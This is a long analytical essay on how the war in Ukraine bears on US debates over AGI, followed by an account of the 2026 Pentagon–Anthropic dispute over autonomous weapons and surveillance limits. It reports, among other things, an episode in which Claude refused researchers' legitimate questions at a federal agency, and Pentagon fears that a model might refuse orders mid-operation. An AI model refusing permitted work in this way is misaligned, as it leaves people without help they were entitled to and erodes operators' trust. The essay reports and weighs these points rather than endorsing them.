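Horowitz and Kahn argue against a race to AGI. They say supporters of the race believe that an AGI could improve itself, quickly surpass humans and let the first country to build one lock out its competitors. They also say politicians of both parties had been discussing AGI more often over the previous two years. Their examples include a congressional commission on China that called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and Representative Jill Tokuda, who called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats.

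The commission wanted to reach AGI sooner, while Tokuda worried about what it might do. Someone could oppose the race to AGI because they share her worry. Horowitz and Kahn treat both positions as signs of a "fixation on AGI", but nearly all of their arguments are against the race.

| Premise | Evidence in the essay | What the war in Ukraine could add |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is probably not close | GPT-5 looked like a normal advance, and models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 | Next to nothing |
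| Nobody agrees on what AGI is, so the race has no finish line | Researchers disagree, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a useful concept" | Nothing |
| A technology's effects depend on how people adopt it | Electricity and the combustion engine | A good recent example |
| China puts more emphasis on adoption | Robots, and a plan to spread AI across industries by 2027 | Little |

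Altman compared OpenAI's research to the Manhattan Project shortly before the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the model was a letdown when it seemed only somewhat better than the last one. The letdown is evidence about the pace of progress, but Horowitz and Kahn had only a few weeks of that evidence. It also can't have been what first made them skeptical, because in June they had already written in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) that treating AI like nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical governance.

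The premise about definitions is weaker than it looks. If a goal is vague, that is a good reason not to organize a race around it, but a poor reason to ignore the subject. Horowitz made a similar complaint about the word "drone" to Schneider, in the interview that is also the source of Joshi's hit rates. He said people use it for cruise missiles, loitering munitions, surveillance aircraft and uncrewed aircraft that fire weapons. Despite that complaint, he wanted ten times as much money for Replicator.

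Evidence from Ukraine could have supported the premise about adoption. Horowitz and Kahn point out that Benjamin Franklin showed lightning to be electricity in 1752, but most homes did not have power outlets until long after Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s. The combustion engine dates from 1876, and Ford came to dominate the car market by improving production rather than engines. Adoption was much quicker in Ukraine, where developers adapted public computer-vision models to cheap drones within a few years. Horowitz and Kahn may have left this out because their proposals mostly concern office work: AI training for civil servants, better data systems, and help with maintenance, logistics and acquisition paperwork.

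They oppose pursuing AGI "at the expense of near-term adoption," but they don't tell officials to stop thinking about it. They say that some policies, such as subsidies for chipmaking and investment in electricity, help with both AGI and ordinary AI.

But they do not name a program that lost money or staff to AGI. They blame decades of siloing and bureaucracy for how far behind the government's computing and data systems are. Steckler's eight barriers to military adoption don't include distraction by AGI either. The essay makes a good case that adoption matters and that the government is bad at it, but it doesn't establish that AGI is the reason.

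Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarized the essay as advice on competing with China through practical applications, rather than as an essay about the war in Ukraine. It paired the summary with a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that China was "nanoseconds behind" on AI.

### What Horowitz does say about Ukraine

About six weeks after the essay appeared, Horowitz said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are We Ready?* that "you don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons, as Ukraine frankly shows." He meant that precise mass does not require frontier models, not that the war has made them look unimportant. He had just said that AI could change warfare even more than precise mass has, through logistics, software that helps commanders combine information from many sensors, and eventually targeting.

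His doubts about AGI come from the history of military innovation. He told Schneider that people who expect AGI to transform war make two questionable assumptions. The first is that AGI will arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in capability. AI might instead keep improving, and people might still be arguing in 15 years about whether AGI had arrived, since they tend to stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but their government will be slow to use them, while China will make them later but adopt them faster.

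On the podcast he gave two historical examples. The Prussians beat France in 1870 with the railroad, the rifle and the telegraph, none of which they had invented. The British invented the aircraft carrier but treated it as a spotter for battleships.

Horowitz does think being first can matter a great deal. Stealth aircraft gave the United States an enormous advantage because they were expensive and complicated and had no civilian market, so nobody else was paying for the research. Frontier models don't fit this pattern well. They cost a great deal to develop, but they have a huge civilian market, and a trained model is cheap to copy. Schneider mentioned that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, seemed to be about three months behind American ones. If rivals can stay that close, being first won't shut them out. But if the leading models start to speed up their own development, even a short lead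 could grow, and the history of railroads would be a poor guide.

Horowitz is impressed by the drones and still has high expectations for AI. In the conversation where he called terminal guidance "a game changer," Joshi mentioned that the Royal Air Force does not expect a viable autonomous fighter before 2040. Horowitz replied that militaries were probably underestimating how quickly the AI would advance, though bureaucracy might still delay the aircraft. He was also working on AGI in the month the essay came out, as one of the editors of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint publication of the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania.

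### Doubts that have nothing to do with drones

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, is far more dismissive. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He means a single system that exceeds humans in every area of cognition, a much higher standard than matching them on most tasks.

He argues in part that predictions about AGI contradict each other. He quotes a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others that describes AI both as a key source of order in the world and as a destabilizing force, and he notes that a logician can derive anything from a contradiction. But AI could be destabilizing during a race and impose order after someone had won it. Even if the book does contradict itself, that does not make AGI less likely.

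His point about incentives is better. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative investment in American data centers by 2029. The companies that want this money benefit from talk of AGI, and defense contractors benefit from the fear that China will build it first. Officials should therefore give little weight to a company's announcement that AGI is near. They shouldn't count it as evidence against AGI either, because a company with that much at stake would promote AGI whether or not it was near. For the same reason, they should give little weight to the hit rates that sellers of drone guidance report.

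Lindsay also argues that AI cannot take over the judgment at the center of war. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to decide what they want and what they are willing to die for. He leaves out some evidence from Ukraine that would have supported his argument, such as the soldiers who told Bondar they did not trust software to choose targets. His essay mentions Ukraine only as "a smoldering nuclear crisis", one of several political dangers that worry him more than AGI does.

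Other skeptics have different reasons. In May 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a threshold anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). An essay in Lawfare criticizes blind faith in deep learning, the technique behind frontier models, and cites a survey in which AI researchers did not give full automation of labor a 50 percent chance until the 2100s. Drone trackers also use neural networks, so their success is hardly a reason to doubt deep learning.

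These doubts would be just as strong if Russia had never invaded Ukraine. Reading any of these people, or trying GPT-5, could have made an official skeptical of AGI in 2025.

### Eric Schmidt's op-ed and his drones

Eric Schmidt, the founder of the company behind the Hornet and the Bumblebee, seems a much better example of someone the war drew away from AGI. On August 19, 2025, he and Selina Xu published a New York Times op-ed titled "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.", which the blog New Savanna (2025) excerpted. They wrote that nobody knows how soon AGI will come, and that the fixation on it was alienating the public and causing companies to pass up uses for existing technology. They feared that the United States would fall behind China, which they thought cared far less about surpassing humans.

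In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell treats this as a major reversal. A few months earlier, Schmidt had written in the Wall Street Journal that AI at the level of the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. Farrell credits him with doing more than anyone to spread the beliefs in Washington that competition with China is everything, that AGI is around the corner, that whoever gets it first will probably win, and that America's control over advanced chips is its great advantage. Several people who served under Biden told the writer Graham Webster that such beliefs helped motivate the restrictions on China's access to chips. So at least some senior officials took AGI very seriously during the war.

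Schmidt's drone business was growing just before the op-ed. On July 3, as chief executive of Swift Beat, he signed an agreement to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date* describes him as the link between Silicon Valley thinking and Ukraine's strike drones. He had a close view of the combat evidence and a commercial interest in the kind of AI his op-ed favored, although he had agreed to sell to Ukraine at cost.

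Schmidt's drone business is a poor explanation for his change of tone, despite the suggestive timing. Bumblebees were already flying in combat by the spring of 2025, so he was in the business while he was still promoting AGI. That March, he also co-wrote the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They warned against a government crash program to build AGI because they feared what a race for superhuman AI might lead to (Fortune, 2025). Horowitz and Kahn oppose the same kind of program because they think AGI probably isn't close. An official could therefore reject a Manhattan Project for AGI for either reason.

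Wang is just as hard to classify. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Less than two months later, he co-wrote a paper against racing.

Schmidt did not give up on AGI either. In *How the U.S. Can Lead*, a December 2025 essay in Time, Schmidt (2025) wrote that AGI "could shift the global balance of power". By then he was a major drone supplier. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* that a source close to Perennial Autonomy had confirmed in April 2026 that Ukraine had received tens of thousands of the first version of the Bumblebee drone.

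### What good terminal guidance says about AGI

The war would have been a weak argument even if these writers had used it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will arrive within ten years. The official then learns that terminal guidance works well on cheap drones. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing good guidance if AGI is near divided by the chance of seeing it if AGI is far off.

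Because terminal guidance needs only a small vision model, engineers can build it without being anywhere close to AGI, and they could also build it if AGI were two years away. Say the chance of seeing it is 90 percent in both cases:

new odds = 1/4 × (0.90 / 0.90) = 1/4

The official should still think there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within ten years. That estimate changes little if the two figures differ slightly. Suppose a world close to AGI has slightly better AI of every kind, so that good guidance is 95 percent likely if AGI is near and 85 percent likely if it is far off. The official's estimate then rises to about 22 percent.

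Good drone guidance would halve the estimate, to 10 percent, only if it were 2.25 times as likely with AGI far off as with AGI near (90 percent versus 40 percent, for example). It is hard to see why progress toward AGI would make it so much harder to teach a drone to follow a truck.

The absence of frontier models from attack drones is also very weak evidence about how close AGI is. FPV drones have small chips and face jamming, so we wouldn't expect them to carry frontier models whether AGI is near or far, and the likelihood ratio is again about 1.

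GPT-5's reception is better evidence because GPT-5 was an attempt at more general AI. Suppose a disappointing release was 40 percent likely if AGI was near and 70 percent likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.57, which lowers a 20 percent estimate that AGI is near to 12.5 percent. Both likelihoods are guesses, but anyone who thinks they differ should revise their estimate at least a little.

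Some combat evidence could bear on AGI in the same way. Militaries have begun to use frontier models in command posts. If those models kept failing at planning and analysis there while their laboratory scores rose, that would be a reason to think the scores were misleading.

Combat evidence that guidance works can still change where the next dollar should go. Suppose a ministry has $1 million left over and can spend it on guidance modules or on a study of AGI. It values the study at 50 points, and the modules at 100 points if they work and zero if they don't. Before seeing any combat evidence, it gives the modules a 30 percent chance of working, so their expected value is 30 points and it funds the study. If the evidence then raises that chance to 90 percent, their expected value rises to 90 points and it funds the modules instead.

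The war drew money away from AGI work, but the ministry has not changed its estimate of how likely or how dangerous AGI is. An outsider would be wrong to infer from the shift in funding that this estimate had fallen.

The result also depends on how many modules and how much AGI research the ministry already has. A budget of $1 million buys about 13,000 modules at $75 each. They are worth a lot to an army that has none, but less to one that has already equipped most of its drones. Similarly, a ministry that has never studied AGI would probably learn the most from its first study. The combat evidence therefore supports buying the first modules more strongly than it supports never funding a study of AGI.

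### China, planning and AGI away from the front

CSET, the center where Kahn works, disputed the premise about China in a reply to op-eds by Schmidt and by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's joint AI center. CSET agrees that the focus on large language models is distracting American companies from practical uses, but it finds that China has not put less emphasis on AGI. The Chinese state supports both practical uses and AGI, and it backs several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through machines acting in the physical world.

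Several leading Chinese scientists think this last route, "embodied" AI, is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI. If so, the robots that Horowitz and Kahn count as adoption may also be AGI research. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that China is investing in AGI, so their disagreement with CSET is partly about emphasis. But if the Chinese scientists are right, success with robots would be slight evidence that AGI is near, and it should make officials a little more concerned about AGI.

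Uncertainty can also be a reason to prepare. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but still calls the question of whether to prevent it potentially more consequential than the debate over today's AI. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about. One of their examples is the invasion of Ukraine, which upended the Biden administration's hope for "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. They use the war as a reason to plan for an AI crisis. Predd and Horowitz were among the editors of the AGI collection.

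If AGI came, drones might be among the least likely places to find its effects. Horowitz himself suggested to Schneider that it could matter by producing materials that make aircraft harder to detect on radar, batteries good enough for energy weapons, and new ways to communicate with machines underwater. These are research results, and a drone's hit rate in the Donbas has no bearing on whether a future system could produce them.

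The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026) goes much further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press. He expects AGI within a decade and thinks existing military theory is inadequate for it. He imagines AGI using cyberattacks, financial collapse and convincing false media against a society until its people can no longer agree on what is real. In one scenario, China moves against Taiwan, and 80 percent of Taiwanese people suddenly stop wanting to resist. The scenario also includes drone swarms, but the change of mind decides the outcome. He also expects AGI to compress a century of research into a few years, which could transform every other weapon.

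His essay shows that a military press will publish someone who takes AGI very seriously. It is much less convincing as a forecast, because it relies heavily on fictional scenarios and on writers who already expect superintelligence. Its central idea is also nearly impossible to test, since the losers of such a war might never know it had happened. Horowitz told Schneider that threat arguments nobody could falsify made him nervous.

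The two also disagree about whether a country might attack to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Zweibelson thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike for some societies. Horowitz replies that the attacker would have to believe that AGI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew what to hit and when. He finds this very unlikely, especially against a nuclear power that could strike back. Their disagreement depends largely on how much a short lead would matter. Zweibelson writes that a lead of three to six months might not be enough to protect the United States and its allies, but that one or two years might be. Horowitz doubts that there will be a decisive finish line.

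### What 2026 did to the case

Some of the evidence from 2025 was soon outdated. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best language models still had many of the problems of 2022, including shallow reasoning. That was already debatable, since OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 a year earlier. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, shortened its timelines. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, an AI so good at programming that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Three months later his median estimate was mid-2028. The group had expected fast progress from the start, so its forecasts are not neutral, but it revised them because of new results that Horowitz and Kahn could not have seen.

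Their argument about adoption has held up better. Horowitz and Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, had made it in an earlier article, saying that amateurs talk about model parameters and professionals talk about adoption. Better models don't fix a slow procurement system. If anything, they increase what the Pentagon loses by being slow.

But that advice assumes officials can concentrate on existing AI without following the frontier closely. They can do so for a drone tracker, which a Ukrainian company can train on a small dataset, but not for a frontier model that can break into computer networks, an ability testers were measuring in 2026. A military that wants to use such a model, or defend itself against one, has to follow what the frontier laboratories are building next.

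## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

The Pentagon buys AI from the frontier laboratories, which is one way for a military to follow their work. In early 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, one of its main suppliers. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier that set such limits. Neither side relied much on evidence from combat in the dispute.

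### Contracts, GenAI.mil and the "AI-first" memorandum

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by Judge Rita Lin that describes the dispute in detail. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 1.5 percent of the $53.6 billion the Pentagon later sought for drones, though private investors had already paid to develop the models.

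The contracts were partly about future models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Savage Minds, a commentary site, quotes contract language under which the companies provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise" from later models. This interest in later models is closer to concern about AGI than anything in the drone budget, although the quoted language is about "near-frontier" models and doesn't mention AGI.

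In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that "maybe 80,000" people in the department had used AI before the launch and that up to 2 million a week were now using it.

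That is a 25-fold increase, but the first number is a rough guess and the second is a weekly high. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also made the platform mandatory. The figures are therefore better evidence of access than of usefulness. A task force has placed technical experts with operational units to help them use the models in their daily work. This is close to the adoption Horowitz and Kahn called for in their essay on AGI.

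In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" warfighting force. He promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" and, in the same part of the memorandum, told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic had already been resisting such a provision for weeks.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start, and the Pentagon had still granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

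Starting in December, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In remarks that SecurityWeek reported, Michael said he gave Anthropic scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and the company offered an exception for each. He decided exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

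Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

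Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language made "virtually no progress" on the company's two limits, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determinations on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

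### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the second while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the military's supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the appeals court's order undid Lin's injunction, but the two orders concerned different laws.

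The final rulings also reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the difference largely to how each law defines a supply chain risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (September 25) |
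| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation and related measures | Pentagon may remove Claude and exclude it from defense contracts |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel the company's services, kept negotiating after the designation and were still discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer model with strong cyber abilities. The D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that motive didn't matter under the second law.

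The courts also differed on how much weight to give past incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention episode that Lin discusses. That episode is weak evidence of what the military's version would do in a war, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

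On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. As December began, no decision had been reported, one designation was blocked and the other was in force. The Pentagon still disfavored Claude, but there was no government-wide ban.

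### Reliability and authority

Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, fearing that AI would work well enough to assemble scattered public data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

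The Pentagon's argument was mainly about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A phone call would be too slow to help against a hypersonic missile, but Michael also says Anthropic offered him an exception for that case, which the two sides could presumably have written into the contract in advance. Amodei denied wanting a say in particular operations, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

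Both arguments can be right, since a company may know better than its customer where its model fails, and a military may still be right not to let a supplier decide what it does in a war. Michael's position would be stronger if the law already kept unreliable models out of weapons, but the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the military's AI models. Directive 3000.09 requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days and explains why. A promise to use Claude only lawfully therefore did little to address concerns about Claude's reliability.

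The Pentagon, for its part, argued that Claude could be unreliable because it might refuse an order. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model mid-operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted his warning. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see the military's prompts. Its limits on military use are contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them.

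The D.C. Circuit was more persuaded by a risk that doesn't depend on later access. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, so a model could arrive with a tendency to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch many refusals but perhaps not one that occurs only in unusual conditions. This is the government's best argument against Anthropic, but it also gives some support to Amodei's, because a model that might behave unexpectedly in unusual conditions is a poor choice for a fully autonomous weapon.

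Laboratory evidence from later in the year also supports him. In November the evaluation firm Vals AI published a test in which it asked general models to mark military targets in battlefield scenes and satellite photographs. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that most of them did so, and that some marked civilians, surrendering soldiers or a school. Anthropic's models were among the most willing to mark targets. The results suggest that a general model can readily select targets but choose them badly, though the drone scenes were computer-generated and the reported results don't include a comparison with human analysts or specialized software.

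It's also unclear how strictly the Pentagon applied its principle to other companies. SecurityWeek reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to all lawful uses. Yet in July OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are nearly the limits Anthropic wanted. If they are binding, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. If they only restate existing law and policy, they protect less than OpenAI's wording implies. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo that called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater."

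Even the number of limits is in dispute. Amodei wrote about two exceptions. On November 20 Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to a CNBC quote in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic had announced rules against using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. Those rules may have given Michael more grounds for his complaint, but they can't explain the designation, which came more than seven months before them.

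### Whether they meant the same weapons

Amodei mentioned Ukraine in passing. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" were vital to the defense of democracy, and he contrasted them with fully autonomous ones. His description of the weapons in Ukraine was slightly out of date, because Russia's V2U drone had probably been choosing its own targets there for months by then.

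Michael's best-known examples came from outside the war in Ukraine. Besides the Chinese missile and the drone swarm, he talked to Pirate Wires about Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, whose interceptors would have to tell warheads from decoys. Most of his examples were future attacks that would leave no time for a human decision. The Pentagon thus justified its demand with threats that nobody in Ukraine had tested, although Anthropic used the war there to explain which autonomy it supported.

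Both sides used the phrase "autonomous weapons", which covers very different software. In a Times of Israel blog, Yudilevich quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as saying that the American military has used autonomous weapon systems for more than 40 years. Those systems can't depend on language models, which are much newer. Anthropic's limit applied only to its own products, so it would not have stopped the Pentagon from buying such weapons or the small vision models that steer drones.

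| System | Likely software | Would Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance on an FPV drone | Small vision model | No, because a person picks the target |
| Drone that searches for targets, such as the V2U | Small vision model | Only if it used Claude, which is far too large for the drone's computer |
| Missile interceptor that sorts warheads from decoys | Probably specialized sensor software | Only if it used Claude, and Anthropic had offered an exception for missile defense |
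| Voice control of a drone swarm | Language model, with other software on the drones | Depends on who picks the targets |
| Program that ranks targets for a commander | Possibly a language model | Not while a person makes the decision |

For the first three systems, the limit would have made little difference to the Pentagon, which probably would not have used Claude in them anyway. In the case of the swarm, Anthropic had itself applied to use language models for voice control of drone swarms, according to GZERO Media (2026), so it was willing to work on weapons short of full autonomy. Such a product would stay within Anthropic's limit if a commander named each target and the model only translated the orders, but it would cross the limit if the commander told the swarm to destroy any vehicles it found, because the software would then choose the targets.

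A language model is most likely to influence who dies when it ranks targets. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons has the least effect on this use, since a person still approves the attack. Hit rates from Ukraine hardly help evaluate it, because they don't measure whether the targets were the right ones.

### Frontier models in Venezuela and Iran

The military was already using Claude in operations during the dispute. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), states that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. Evidence of its use in particular operations comes mainly from press reports. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's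 president, Nicolás Maduro.

Claude's use in the Iran conflict is better documented. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report from March that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing campaign. CNBC later reported the same. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could mean a frontier model, narrow recognition software or both.

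The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that no frontier model was publicly known to have operated inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of its models. By November, Michael was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities. This is plausible, since Vincent (2026) had reported a plan to move classified work to other models in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In saying so, Michael did not deny that American forces had used Claude earlier in the year.

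Anthropic's reported questions about how the military was using Claude helped start the dispute. In February the company denied that it had raised concerns with industry partners outside routine technical discussions, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) story. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or thought using it was wrong. Doubt about its ability would have been valuable evidence because the executive knew the model.

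General models have therefore been used in combat, and "laboratory AI" no longer describes all of them. So far, though, the record shows mostly that militaries used them. Nobody has published how often Claude's analysis was right in Iran, how many of its suggestions commanders followed or whether planning improved. The evidence for its usefulness is indirect. Anthropic says its government customers have given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Michael has recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how much they depended on the company (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). The Pentagon also kept using Claude in a war after its own secretary had denounced Anthropic, which could mean that Claude was very good or only that it was hard to replace quickly.

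The value of the assurance that humans make the final decisions depends on how carefully they review the software's proposals. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 30 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors, 10 bad targets get through. If they are hurried and catch only a tenth, 27 get through, almost as many as with no review. In both cases, officials could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

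### Three people in an office for ten

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was in effect asking others to trust its oversight of AI. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a reason to doubt that oversight. As of February 2026, the month Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

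Despite the vacancies, cloud providers and Pentagon staff evaluated each new version of Claude before the military used it, and the directive's senior reviews of autonomous weapons are a separate process. But one would expect a responsible-AI office to work out how a planning cell should review a language model's suggestions, which the weapons directive wasn't written to cover. The Pentagon had also cut its weapons-testing office by nearly three-quarters the year before, so it was short of staff in two offices that could have shown whether Amodei was right about reliability.

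## AGI and "super intelligence" in US defense law and policy, 2025–2026

In December 2025, nearly four years into the war in Ukraine, Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AI more advanced than any in existence. The Pentagon was already short of people to oversee the AI it used. Lawmakers addressed AGI in defense bills in both 2025 and 2026, which is some evidence that the war had not turned Washington away from AGI.

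The executive branch's interest in AGI is harder to judge. In the fall of 2026 it began calling AI "super intelligence". The new name is very weak evidence of such interest, although it looks like strong evidence.

### From Rounds's bill to Section 1535

On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and contrasted it with narrow AI designed for specific tasks. A drone's target tracker is clearly narrow by this definition. The words "with the potential to" make the definition fairly loose, since a system might qualify before it had matched human performance on any task.

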